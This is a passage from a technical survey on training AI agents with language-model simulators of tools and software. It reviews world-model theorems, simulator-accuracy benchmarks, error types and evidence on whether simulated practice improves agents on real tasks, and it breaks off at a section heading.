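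Two theorems work in the opposite direction, from what an agent can do to what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, and that the model is more accurate when the decisions are better. The set has to include changes to every relevant variable, and the proof covers only decisions that do not alter the environment, such as a diagnosis. It does not cover actions like restarting a server, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

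The theorem describes agents that already succeed and does not guarantee that any particular training will produce one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data leave the causal relations undetermined. The bare server logs leave them undetermined, so an agent that learns only from those logs cannot learn a causal model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents that do change their environment. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made of up to n successive steps, and that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then its choices reveal the probability P of each transition, with an error of at most

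√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. For example, one goal might require an action to work at most 60 times out of 100, and the other more than 60 times. The agent's choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely, and changing the threshold narrows down the probability that the action works. For a transition that happens 67.5% of the time, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7 percentage points.

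The guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because they can act perfectly without such a model. It also assumes that the agent sees the environment's full state, which is not true when a fault's severity is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to environments whose state is partly hidden.

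In their own test, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random actions in a small artificial environment, and recovered the environment's transitions with a low average error. Random actions have no hidden causes, so those records amounted to experimental data. The theorem also applies better to new goals than to new conditions. If two variables change together, an agent can plan well for any goal without knowing which one causes the other, but it may need to know this once someone alters one of them.

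*Qwen-AgentWorld* cites the 2025 theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. That is a fair reading, but the theorem does not show that a simulator can supply an accurate world model, because it applies to whichever environment the agent has mastered. An agent that had mastered long tasks inside the server simulator would have learned the simulator's 46% and 77%. If an agent instead handled a wide range of long tasks well on real servers, its choices would have to reflect how those servers behave, and it must have learned that from the simulator, its earlier training or the servers themselves.

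## How accurately do language models predict what tools and software will do?

An agent trained in a simulator learns how that simulator responds to its actions, so the value of the training depends on how closely those responses match the real system's. Simulated users need different tests, but researchers check simulated tools and software against recordings of real interactions. They give a model the history up to some point and the agent's next action, then compare the model's reply with the real system's.

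### Word-for-word predictions

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested simulators of five text-only environments. GPT-4o played the agent in four of them, producing 40,000 to 70,000 recorded runs in each. For the fifth, they used a public collection of 160,000 calls to online tools. They compared seven models that worked from a prompt alone, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two small open models fine-tuned on the recordings. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly. The table gives the best prompted result, with or without three worked examples, and the result of the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model.

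| Environment | What the simulator must predict | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Results of household commands | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | Results of simple science experiments | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | Replies of a text adventure game | 49% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | Pages of a shopping site | 66% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | Replies of online tools | 0% | 48.9% |

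No prompted model exactly reproduced any reply from the online tools. Exact matching is a strict test, because it counts a reply with the right content in a different layout as wrong. But the prompted models also scored only 6% to 14% on word overlap with the real replies, compared with 79% after fine-tuning.

The 99.9% result for the household is less impressive than it looks, because the simulator's prompt listed the contents of every container, including the closed ones. When the agent opened cabinet 3, the simulator only had to read in its prompt that the cabinet held a mug. The result shows that the model learned the rules of the household and kept track of what had moved, but not that a model can predict the contents of a cabinet it has no information about. The simulators of the game, the shop and the online tools did not have a full description of the starting state.

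The amount of data needed also varied between environments. Accuracy in the household, the laboratory and the game levelled off at about 20,000 recorded runs, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well there as a larger one. Accuracy on the online tools was still rising at 160,000 recorded calls. A model can learn all of a household's few rules, but every new online tool has its own data and conventions.

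### Replies that need a judge

Exact matching makes little sense when many different replies would be acceptable. *Qwen-AgentWorld* introduces AgentWorldBench, a benchmark for such cases. Its 2,170 samples come from real runs by five strong agents and cover command lines, programming, web search, tool calls, and phone, browser and desktop interfaces.

GPT-5.2 compares each simulated reply with the real one and rates the simulated reply from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier turns, realism and overall quality (completeness without padding). The final score is the average of these ratings, rescaled to 0–100, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60% of the replies were right.

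The judge applies different standards to different kinds of text. The result of a calculation or the contents of a file the agent has written must match exactly. For things that were on the machine beforehand, such as the version of an installed program, a plausible value in the right format is enough. Timestamps and process numbers only have to be valid. These rules suit training because agents need to work on many machines, but they also let a simulator score well while making up many of the machine's details.

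To choose the judge, the researchers gave three candidate models pairs of replies, one real and one simulated, and picked the model that was best at telling them apart. All three ranked the simulators in nearly the same order, but some gave higher scores than others, so the ranking is more reliable than the absolute scores.

The larger of the two Qwen-AgentWorld simulators had the best overall score, 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Training on recorded interactions raised the larger model's score by about 4 points and the smaller one's by almost 9. Web search was the hardest area for every model. The best score there was 37.8, compared with about 70 for tool calls and 68 for programming. All three candidate judges rated factual accuracy the weakest of the five qualities.

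Search is hard to simulate, as the information-theoretic argument predicts, because current results depend on pages that the simulator may never have seen, and plausible inventions won't match the real results. Yet an experimental model's search score rose from 20.2 to 32.0 when the researchers ran the reinforcement learning stage on command-line data alone. The model saw no search results in that stage, so the gain probably came from general skills, such as following the history and keeping to the expected format, rather than new knowledge of the web.

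### When an action changes several things

A simulator can also fail when it has all the information it needs. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave models a system's complete current state, a tool call and the tool's source code. The models had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the stored data. The researchers compared these answers with the results of running the real code, using 400 samples from 167 small software environments.

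| Stored fields that change | State correct, DeepSeek-V3.2 | State correct, range of seven models | Reply correct, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99–100% | 84% |
| 1–2 | 22% | 22–50% | 80% |
| 3–6 | 8.5% | 8.5–17.5% | 76.5% |
| 7–12 | 4% | 4–28% | 26% |

The models almost always recognised when nothing should change, but when there were exactly five changes to predict, none got more than 4% of the cases right. Some did better with seven or more changes because many of those updates are repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates on a rental calendar. On a larger set of 1,300 samples, accuracy also fell, from 53–81% with one change to 1–6% with five.

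The last column matters for training because an agent usually sees only the reply. If the reply is right but the stored data are wrong, the error stays hidden until a later step depends on the data. For four of the seven models, 50% to 64% of the failures with three or more changes came with a perfectly correct reply.

Exact matching lowers these scores. When a user enters a one-time passcode, for example, the software must update five fields, including the time of verification, which no model can work out from the code. Qwen3.5-397B identified all five fields but failed because its time was 34 seconds off. The other six models made additional mistakes.

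A field of this kind, such as a clock value or an automatically generated record number, appears in 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes. If it were the only error in all of those failures, ignoring it would raise GPT-5.4's success rate on samples with three or more changes from 19% to about 42%, and DeepSeek's from 8% to about 30%. These are upper limits, since many of the failures contained other errors. Even so, both models would fail on more than half of the samples.

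Liu and colleagues first tested the seven models without step-by-step reasoning, then repeated the test with it switched on. DeepSeek's accuracy on state-changing actions rose from 10% to 19%, but no other model gained more than about 2.4 points, and the best reached only 24.7%. Fine-tuning helped somewhat more. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on such transitions got 45.3% of all samples right, against 42.3% for the best of the seven large models without reasoning. But it got only 2% right when five fields changed.

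### Models from the second half of 2026

These results come from models released before the summer of 2026. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty simulators, most of them newer, on 1,632 items from programming, business software, games, science and dialogue. Each item gives the history of an interaction and one final action, and a program supplies the correct result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 28.1%. There were 631 items that no model solved.

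The average success rate was 43% when the final action changed nothing and 27% when it changed only the objects it named. The rate was 5% when the action also affected objects it did not name, as when deleting a folder deletes the files inside it. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of these last cases, and the next best model solved 8%.

Success also fell, from 42% to 11%, when the answer depended on an event more than 40 turns back. Neither drop proves that distance or side effects cause the errors, because most of the hard items are long artificial audits. One wrong value fails the whole audit, so the figures overstate how often an ordinary tool reply would be wrong.

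In one audit, the rules depend on a hidden number that no reply displays. Earlier actions set or change it 49 times over 720 turns. GPT-6 Astra worked out that the number was 89. Grok 4.6 got 262 and applied every rule correctly to that wrong number. Saban and colleagues read 22 items closely and found that the models differed mainly in how well they tracked such hidden values, and less in how they applied the rules.

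Four Claude models also declined a total of 3,696 requests, almost always because safeguards against cyberattacks blocked the task. The benchmark counts each refusal as a failure, and a refusal is no more useful than a wrong answer to a developer who wants to simulate a command line. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with 26.4% even though it declined 41% of the items.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* reports GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in four of AgentWorldBench's seven areas, all within three points of GPT-5.4's. The paper also describes a simulator that consults rules and examples drawn from recorded runs and keeps an explicit record of the current state. These additions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by 2 to 10 points, so they helped more overall than replacing GPT-5.4 with the newer model did.

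### Invented facts, lost state and broken rules

The errors in these tests fall into three groups, which affect training in different ways.

*Invented facts* are details the simulator makes up about something it has no information on, or that nobody asked for. In EnvSimBench, one tool call requested an analysis of a single Japanese stock, Toyota. DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that the tool had analysed two stocks and added a full set of figures for Sony. An invented customer record can be harmless in training, as the airline example showed, but invented search results do more damage because the agent's task is to find out what is true.

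*Lost state* means that the simulator fails to account for something that has already happened. In one GlobeBench game, earlier turns had used up a crafting limit, but Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the next attempt would succeed. DeepSeek-V3.2 once replied that a task was already complete, although its prompt listed the task as in progress. If this happens during training, the right action may fail or the wrong one succeed, which makes the reward a poor guide to which action was better.

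*Broken rules* are the most direct threat to what the agent learns. The simulator may reject an action that the real software would accept, or accept one that the real software would reject. A tool call in EnvSimBench submitted three valid wildlife sightings. Three models rejected them, claiming that latitudes such as 38.75 were invalid. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates entered within one minute, although they were more than eleven days apart. The tool's code, which all the models were given, contains no such rules. The models apparently relied on how such software usually works. An agent that practised with these models would learn to avoid a correct action.

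Better models can correct errors caused by lost state, and many caused by broken rules, because they can work out the right answer from the history, the tool's code or its documentation. GPT-6 Astra's lead on the long audits suggests this is already happening. But greater capability alone does not supply a missing fact about a particular system, because the limit from information theory still applies.

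### Fifty steps in a row

AgentWorldBench, EnvSimBench and GlobeBench all test one step at a time, starting from a correct history. In simulated training, the simulator builds on its own earlier replies, so errors can accumulate. If each reply is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of 50 correct replies in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance is about 95% if each reply is right 99.9% of the time, and about 0.5% if each is right 90% of the time.

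The calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that errors are independent and that they all matter. One false reply can cause others, which makes the outcome worse than the formula predicts, but many errors do not affect whether the agent succeeds.

Li and colleagues measured the combined effect with a replay test. An agent first attempts tasks in the real environment, which gives a baseline success rate. It then attempts the same tasks in the simulator, and the researchers replay those actions in the real environment. The *consistency ratio* is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the baseline. A ratio near 1 means that the actions the agent chose in the simulator work about as well in reality as those it chose in the real environment. The ratio can exceed 1 if the actions chosen in the simulator happen to work better.

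With the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter simulator, the average ratio across seven agents was 0.96 for the household, 0.91 for the laboratory, 0.92 for the adventure game and 0.67 for the shop. The shop's simulator predicted 79% of steps correctly, so by the simple formula it would get five steps in a row right only 31% of the time. The agents did much better than that, which suggests that many of the mismatches were harmless.

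The simulated shop was weakest at search, because the simulator had to make up which products a query would return. GPT-4o completed 29% of the shopping tasks in the real environment and 17% in the simulator, a ratio of 0.56. Its simulated plans also succeeded about 17% of the time when replayed. When the researchers started the simulated runs from real search results, the ratio rose to nearly 1. The simulator evidently handled the rest of the shop well enough once it had the search results, which it could not have worked out itself.

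An agent can also succeed often in a simulator with plans that fail in the real environment. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* applied the same replay test to simulators that were prompted but not fine-tuned. In the household world, an agent succeeded in 93% of tasks in the real environment and 97% in simulation, but only 3% of its simulated plans worked when replayed. In the science world, it succeeded in 92.5% of tasks in simulation and 45% on replay.

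In one household run, the agent tried to place a tissue box with a "put" command that the real environment does not support. The simulator reported success and kept its later responses consistent with that error until the task appeared complete. In the real environment, the box would have stayed in the agent's hands. When the simulator could consult material from 40 recorded runs and kept track of the state, it correctly treated the command as having no effect, and the agent then found the valid command, "move". Overall, the agent succeeded less often in this second simulator, at 88%, but 85% of its plans worked when replayed in the real environment. Success in a simulator is therefore poor evidence that the simulator is accurate, and a simulator that accepts invalid commands can teach agents to use them.

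The need for particular facts is even clearer in customer service. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) had models plan whole tasks in simulation, then carried out the plans in the actual test environment. One simulator, in the style of Simia, wrote each reply in one go. Another could look up records in the real system without changing them. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on retail tasks, 9.7% of plans made with the Simia-style simulator succeeded, compared with 66.7% of those made with the simulator that could look up records.

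This is a stricter test than training requires, since an agent can learn a good habit from invented records, as in the airline example. The 9.7% result shows that the simulator could not replace that database, but not that practicing with such a simulator is useless.

A simulator's accuracy also depends on which agent is using it. The fine-tuned simulators had learned from recordings of GPT-4o, and weaker agents often made moves that the recordings did not cover. In a separate test in the science world, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49 when the simulator had learned from GPT-4o's runs alone, and 0.81 when the same number of runs came from four different agents. The ratio for the four agents themselves fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so a simulator that was accurate at the start may become less so.

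### Using an imperfect simulator

An imperfect simulator can still be useful. In the shopping environment, a purchase is final and ends the task. Li and colleagues let agents try each purchase in the simulator first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. This raised the success rate of all seven agents. With at most two checks per task, GPT-4-turbo improved from 18% to 33%, while GPT-5 improved only from 51% to 53%. Allowing more checks did not always help.

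They also compared real and simulated practice. The same agent, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with reinforcement learning, produced 1,000 successful runs in the real environment and 1,000 in the simulator. For the simulated runs, the simulator also determined success. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on each set and tested both on real tasks. The agent trained on simulated runs did as well as the one trained on real runs in the science world, and about as well in the shop. An agent trained on both sets did better than either in the science world, though it also had twice as much data.

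The result supports simulation, but it does not mean that 1,000 simulated runs can replace 1,000 real ones from the start, because the simulator had itself learned from 40,000 real runs in the science world and 70,000 in the shop. The comparison shows that a simulator can store what those runs revealed about an environment and pass it on in new episodes with little loss. It does not show what an agent gains from a simulator that has never had such data, like the one in Simia.

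## Do agents trained in simulation improve on real tasks?

Agents trained in simulation improve on tests with working software, some of them by a lot, but it is harder to tell how much the simulation contributed. Real data usually reaches the simulator through recorded runs, reference conversations or an answer key, and an agent might gain as much by learning from that data directly. If an agent still scores lower on the same tests than the model that ran the simulation, it may only be learning to do what that model already could.

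### A strong model as the simulator

Li and colleagues tested Simia's agents on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers by looking up and changing records in a working database. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small models they set out to improve, averaged 14.7% on the benchmark's airline and retail tasks.

The agent learned by imitation before any reinforcement learning. The researchers started with about 5,000 seed conversations from APIGen-MT, a public dataset with tasks similar to the benchmark's and recorded replies from working tools. They gave GPT-5 or o4-mini one conversation at a time, along with the tool descriptions, and asked for a new one on a different task. The model wrote the whole conversation at once, including the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning and the tools' replies. A program then repaired or discarded malformed tool calls. This process expanded the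 5,000 conversations to 90,000.

Fine-tuning on the seed conversations alone raised the score from 14.7% to 30.4%. Fine-tuning on the 90,000 simulated ones raised it to 40.1%, and 64 steps of reinforcement learning with o4-mini as the simulator raised it to 42.8%. The seed data alone can account for 15.7 of the 28.1 points gained, while the simulated conversations added 9.7 points and simulated reinforcement learning added 2.7. Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% before fine-tuning, 35.7% after training on the seed conversations, 49.3% after training on the simulated ones, and 51.0% after reinforcement learning.

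An agent trained on 5,000 simulated conversations did better on τ²-Bench than one trained on the 5,000 seeds, so the benefit of simulation did not come only from having more conversations. The choice of simulator also made a difference. An agent trained on 15,000 conversations from GPT-5 scored 40.2% on retail tasks, against 28.7% for one trained on the same number from o4-mini. But on most tasks outside τ²-Bench, agents learned about equally well from the two simulators.

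No agent outscored the models that simulated its training. Even a 32-billion-parameter agent reached 58.9%, while the simulators o4-mini and GPT-5 scored 63.2% and 67.6%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated data can't be more correct than the model that writes them.

### A small model trained on recordings

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, used a much smaller simulator and gave it real experience to learn from. Their system, DreamGym, has three parts:

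- The *experience model* is the simulator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned on recorded runs. A stronger model had added an explanation to each recorded step of why the action led to that result. The experience model learned to write such an explanation before predicting the result. It also gives the reward, which is 1 at the end of a successful run and 0 otherwise.
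- The *replay buffer* is a store of past steps. It starts with real ones and grows as the agent practises. At each step, the experience model receives the most similar examples from the buffer.
- The *task generator* is the experience model again, this time writing variations on tasks of medium difficulty. It finds them by the variance of the rewards, which for a success rate p is p(1 − p). A task that the agent solves in four of eight attempts scores 0.25, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. GRPO learns nothing from the tasks that score 0.

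Chen and colleagues tested the agents in running versions of the WebShop shopping site and the ALFWorld household, and in WebArena, a set of working websites that includes a shop and a forum. The table shows success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO.

| Training | Real steps used to train the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
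|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded real runs | 20,000 | 32.9% | 71.8% | 7.3% |
| Real training | 80,000 | 66.1% | 79.8% | 6.1% |
| Simulated training | 0 | 68.3% | 71.0% | 12.7% |
| Simulated, then real training | 5,000 | 72.1% | 82.4% | 11.2% |

The figure of zero excludes the data used to train the simulator. Chen and colleagues trained it on 3,600 recorded runs from WebShop, 5,200 from ALFWorld and 4,800 from WebArena. Some runs came from people, and others from expert agents or random exploration. A run often has about ten steps, so the simulator probably learned from 36,000 to 52,000 real steps per environment, or about 45% to 65% of the 80,000 steps used in real training. Using the recordings took less effort, however, because many were already public and one simulator could train several agents.

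The 7-billion-parameter agent's result on WebShop was better than most in the study. Chen and colleagues trained three agent models with two reinforcement learning algorithms on WebShop and ALFWorld, which gives 12 comparisons. Agents trained only in simulation scored lower than agents trained only in the real environment in 10 of them, and averaged 3.7 points lower across all 12. After 5,000 more training steps in the real environment, the simulation-trained agents beat those with only real training in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and averaged 3.7 points higher overall.

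The comparison with imitation shows more directly what the simulator added, because imitation also uses recordings. Practising in the simulator was no better than copying 20,000 recorded steps on ALFWorld, but it doubled the success rate on WebShop. Unlike copying successful runs, practice lets an agent try its own actions and learn from its failures. Some of the difference may also come from the amount of data, since the simulator probably learned from more recorded steps than the imitating agent.

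Chen and colleagues argue that practice data must be varied, informative and correct about cause and effect, but need not be perfectly realistic. *Echo* (2026), a paper on learning from people's use of real products, argues that the simulator's fidelity limits what such training can achieve. The results give both positions some support. On WebShop, the 7-billion-parameter agent did as well when trained in simulation as when trained in the real environment. On ALFWorld, it scored 8.8 points lower with simulated training until it had also practised in the real environment.

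Chen and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much an agent's real performance improves. The limit is the improvement estimated inside the simulator, minus a penalty for changing the policy too much at once, minus a penalty for the simulator's errors. The last penalty is

2 × ( ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² )

Here ε_R is the largest error in any reward, R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term ε_P is the largest gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the simulated and real probabilities of what follows an action. If γ is 0.9, R_max is 1, the simulator's rewards are perfect and ε_P is 0.01, the penalty is 3.6, while the highest possible total reward is 10. The theorem therefore guarantees a gain only if the simulator is very accurate in every situation, including rare ones. Agents can still gain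 without the guarantee, because the theorem assumes the worst case.

Because the term is squared, the penalty grows quickly as distant rewards count for more. Long episodes cause trouble in practice too. *DynaWeb* (2026), which trains web agents partly in a learned simulator, found that simulated episodes of four or five steps worked best. In shorter ones, the agent had no time to complete a task, and in longer ones, the simulator's mistakes built up.

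### When simulated practice beats real practice

On WebArena, the 7-billion-parameter agent solved 21 of the 165 test tasks after training in simulation and 10 after training in the real environment. The paper's text reports success rates above 30%, but its results table shows 9.1% to 14.5% for training in simulation across all models and algorithms. The 30% figure fits the relative improvement over other methods reported in the abstract.

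Training in the real environment was at a disadvantage because Chen and colleagues could run only four WebArena servers, which limited the agent to four practice sessions at a time. Some runs also failed to execute, the benchmark's checker misjudged certain tasks, and the researchers kept the faulty runs in the training data. The result shows that a simulator can be more practical than a slow and unreliable real environment, but not that simulated replies are better than real ones.

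Real practice can also be less useful because the environment gives the agent too little explanation. Li and colleagues compared real and simulated practice on OfficeBench, which tests work across programs such as email, calendars and spreadsheets. Their 7-billion-parameter agent had already learned from 30,000 simulated runs, which GPT-5 and o4-mini had written from 76 seed tasks. It then practised on tasks involving one program and was tested on tasks involving two or three.

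| OfficeBench agent | Two programs | Three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| After real training | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| After simulated training | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback. When an action failed, the real programs returned a short, fixed error message. The simulator returned an explanation, for example that an event overlapped with a lunch break, which the agent could use to correct its mistake. A developer could add such explanations to the real programs too, so the result is stronger evidence for informative feedback than for simulation itself.

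The OfficeBench simulator also did not need to invent the data for each task, because its prompt includes the testbed data. Yet according to the paper's abstract, language models can simulate environments "without access to actual testbed data".

A simulator also lets developers control how hard the practice is. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions by searching, with a language model standing in for Google. To build the simulator, they had a model use a real search engine and saved its queries with the documents that came back. A language model labelled each document *useful* if it contained enough information to answer the query and *noisy* if it did not. After fine-tuning on these pairs, the simulator wrote either kind of document, depending on one word in its prompt.

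The prompt also contains the agent's question and the correct answer, so the simulator can write a helpful document about a fact it does not know. The agent's reward depends on how many words its answer shares with the correct one. The question sets therefore supply outside information through both the prompt and the reward, so training is not a closed loop. The documents can still be wrong about other things. One set of results about the 2018 Tour de France correctly put Tom Dumoulin second but put Geraint Thomas, who won, third.

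Sun and colleagues made the simulated search results worse as training went on. For the 7-billion-parameter agent, the chance of a noisy result rose from zero to 25% halfway through training and 75% at the end. They then tested every agent with live Google search on seven sets of questions. The agent trained with the simulator answered 40.9% correctly, compared with 39.5% for one trained with Google. All six models they tried scored higher when trained with the simulator, by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The 64,000 searches in a training run cost about $587 with Google, compared with $71 in computing costs for the largest simulator.

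Agents trained with larger simulators scored higher. A 3-billion-parameter agent scored 32.8% after training with Google, and 30.5%, 33.5% and 34.5% after training with fine-tuned simulators of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The advantage over Google came mainly from varying the chance of a noisy result during training. When that chance stayed at 50%, the agent trained with the largest simulator scored 32.6%, about the same as with Google. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also reports that training with a controllable simulator beat training with a live search engine.

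These comparisons did not use the best real training available. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several 7-billion-parameter search agents under its own conditions. The ZeroSearch agent scored 39.9%. Search-R1, which practises on a stored copy of Wikipedia, scored 39.7% with GRPO but 52.6% with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. An agent that practised on the live web scored 54.6%. The choice of algorithm made a much bigger difference than the choice between simulated and real search.

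Zhang and colleagues' own agent scored highest, at 58.6%, after practising on about 3,600 documents about invented people and organisations. A language model wrote the documents once and an ordinary search program retrieved them, so the same search always returned the same text. The researchers kept only those links between documents that a search could find. This setup avoids the lost state and inconsistent replies that can occur when a language model writes every result afresh.

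These tests are also limited because models already know many of the answers. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had models write their own search results from memory. On the Bamboogle questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 87.2% correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts, about two and a half times its success rate with one attempt. Some of these answers must be lucky guesses, and the model could not reliably pick out the right one. *SSRL* then trained agents to search only their own memory, and reports that they beat ZeroSearch's agents and could use real search without further training. An agent can therefore improve on such tests by getting better at recalling what it already knows.

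### An agent that outscores its simulator

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* describes TRUSTEE, a method that trains agents without a stronger teacher. In one case, the agent is Qwen3-8B, and a second, frozen copy of Qwen3-8B fills every other role.

In each episode, the copy receives up to ten tool descriptions from a public collection of real online services. It writes a task that specifies the user's true goal and level of expertise, the opening message and the tools it expects the agent to call. The agent sees only the opening message, the tool descriptions and some general instructions. The copy then simulates the user and the tools, judges the whole run and gives a reward of 1, 0 or −1.

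The tasks become harder when the average reward is above 0.5 and easier when it falls below 0. Harder tasks can have more tools, longer conversations, vaguer users and stricter judging. The agent also gets less guidance, and at the highest difficulty level it is told only that it is a helpful assistant.

Qwen3-8B was tested before and after this training on τ²-Bench and on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls tools correctly.

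| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, single-turn ("Non-Live") | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Berkeley, single-turn ("Live") | 80.3% | 82.2% |
| Berkeley, multi-turn | 39.9% | 46.4% |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| τ²-Bench, telecoms | 15.8% | 17.5% |

The agent improved on all six tests. The "before" column is also the simulator's score, so the agent became better at these tasks than the model that simulated its practice. Most of the gains are small, and only the 6.5-point gain on multi-turn tool use is large. The gains on τ²-Bench amount to one more task out of 50 for airline, three more out of 114 for retail and two more out of 114 for telecoms.

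The paper offers two explanations for how a model can teach itself. The first is that the judge is given the user's goal and the expected tools, which the agent has to work out. The second is that judging a finished run is easier than producing a good one, as in sharpening. With the user's goal hidden from the simulator, the multi-turn score after training was 43.0% instead of 46.4%, and with the expected tools hidden, it was 44.4%. Both scores were still above the agent's starting point.

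Replacing the copy with a larger simulator, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, did not help, and the agent's multi-turn score after training was 41.3%. The researchers suggest that compressing the large model to save memory may have harmed it. Either way, TRUSTEE's gain does not seem to come from copying a better model.

The gain depends heavily on how the researchers set up the simulated training. When they kept the number of tools at its maximum from the beginning, the multi-turn score fell to 27.4%, from 39.9% for the untrained model. When they kept the simulated users at their least expert and vaguest, it fell to 32.8%. They compared these settings on the same benchmark as their main result, so some of the 6.5-point gain may come from choosing settings that happen to suit that benchmark.

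TRUSTEE also trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not yet learned to follow instructions and was less capable than the simulator. The agent improved but did not overtake the simulator. Its score on the first single-turn test rose from 8.4% to 83.9%, close to the simulator's 87.8%. On multi-turn tool use it rose from 0% to only 7.9%, far below the simulator's 39.9%.

These results are consistent with the data processing inequality. The tool descriptions came from real services, and the researchers' prompts described what good tool use looks like. The agent got better at choosing and calling tools, but it could not have learned from this training what the services would actually reply. The researchers add that most of their tools only look things up, and that they do not know whether a language model can simulate tools that make changes, such as booking a flight, well enough for training.

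### How real the tests were

τ²-Bench has a working database but no human customers. In the tests of both Simia and TRUSTEE, GPT-4.1 played the customer. An agent that has practised with one language model as its customer thus meets another in the test, and a habit that people would dislike may not lower its score. ZeroSearch's agents faced a more realistic test, since they used live Google, although every question had a fixed answer.

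An average score also doesn't show how reliable an agent is. Simia's 32-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 61.7% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 38.6%. For airline tasks, the figures were 56% and 46%.

TRUSTEE also ran its own tests on Simia's published 8-billion-parameter agent. The agent scored higher than the untrained model on airline tasks (38.0% against 24.0%) but lower on everything else, including telecoms tasks, which Simia had not covered (3.5% against 15.8%), and multi-turn tool use (2.0% against 39.9%). The paper concludes that the agent had overfitted, meaning that it had adapted too closely to its training tasks. Some of the drop may come from the format required for tool calls, which differs between tests. An agent that has learned one format can score near zero on a test that requires another.

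Even on retail tasks, which Simia had trained for, the two teams got opposite results. Li and colleagues report that training raised the score from 31.6% to 52.9%, but the TRUSTEE researchers measured 43.0% before training and 35.1% after. Because results can vary this much between set-ups, a difference of a few points between separately published scores means little.

At least one method has been tested with real people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes UserRL, which trains agents with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning, persuasion and working out what a user wants. A mid-sized open model trained this way did better than commercial models, and the tests with people confirmed the result.

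## What do agents pick up in simulation: facts about the world or ways of working?

An agent that does better after simulated training may have learned facts, such as what an airline's database contains, or ways of working, such as looking up a booking before changing it. It may also have learned what an action usually leads to, for example that a search preview rarely contains the whole answer.

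Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to teach agents ways of working rather than facts about the world, because it trains them on their own words and not on the simulator's replies. An agent can still learn a false fact, though, if acting on it earns a reward. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published several experiments with its Qwen-AgentWorld simulators that help distinguish these two kinds of learning.

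### A general simulator and a specialised one

Qwen-AgentWorld's researchers trained its simulators on more than 10 million recorded runs in real environments, from command lines to phone interfaces. They also used specialist text on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control, because a model that simulates a hospital's software needs some medical knowledge. They focused the first stage of training on informative replies, so when a tool mostly repeated its input, they trained on only 5% of its reply.

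They then used the larger simulator to train an agent for OpenClaw, an open-source platform on which AI agents handle email, scheduling, files and programming. The simulator had not been trained on any OpenClaw data. The researchers extracted starting states and user requests from a small pool of real OpenClaw runs, then varied both to create 4,000 simulated environments. The agent's reward was based on a rubric for each task, which listed the conditions a finished job should meet.

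After this practice, a 35-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on the Claw-Eval benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench. When the general-purpose model Qwen3.6-Plus acted as the simulator instead, the agent reached only 66.7 and 47.8. Practice tasks built from real runs therefore helped little without a good simulator. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that search agents trained with simulators that were only prompted did worse than those trained with fine-tuned simulators.

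The recordings may not explain the whole difference. The specialised simulator was built from Qwen3.5-397B, which already predicted environments' replies better than Qwen3.6-Plus did. A comparison with Qwen3.5-397B as the simulator would show more clearly what the recordings added. They added no knowledge of OpenClaw itself, but they probably gave the simulator a general sense of how software behaves, such as how files change and what errors look like.

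### Hidden state and written instructions

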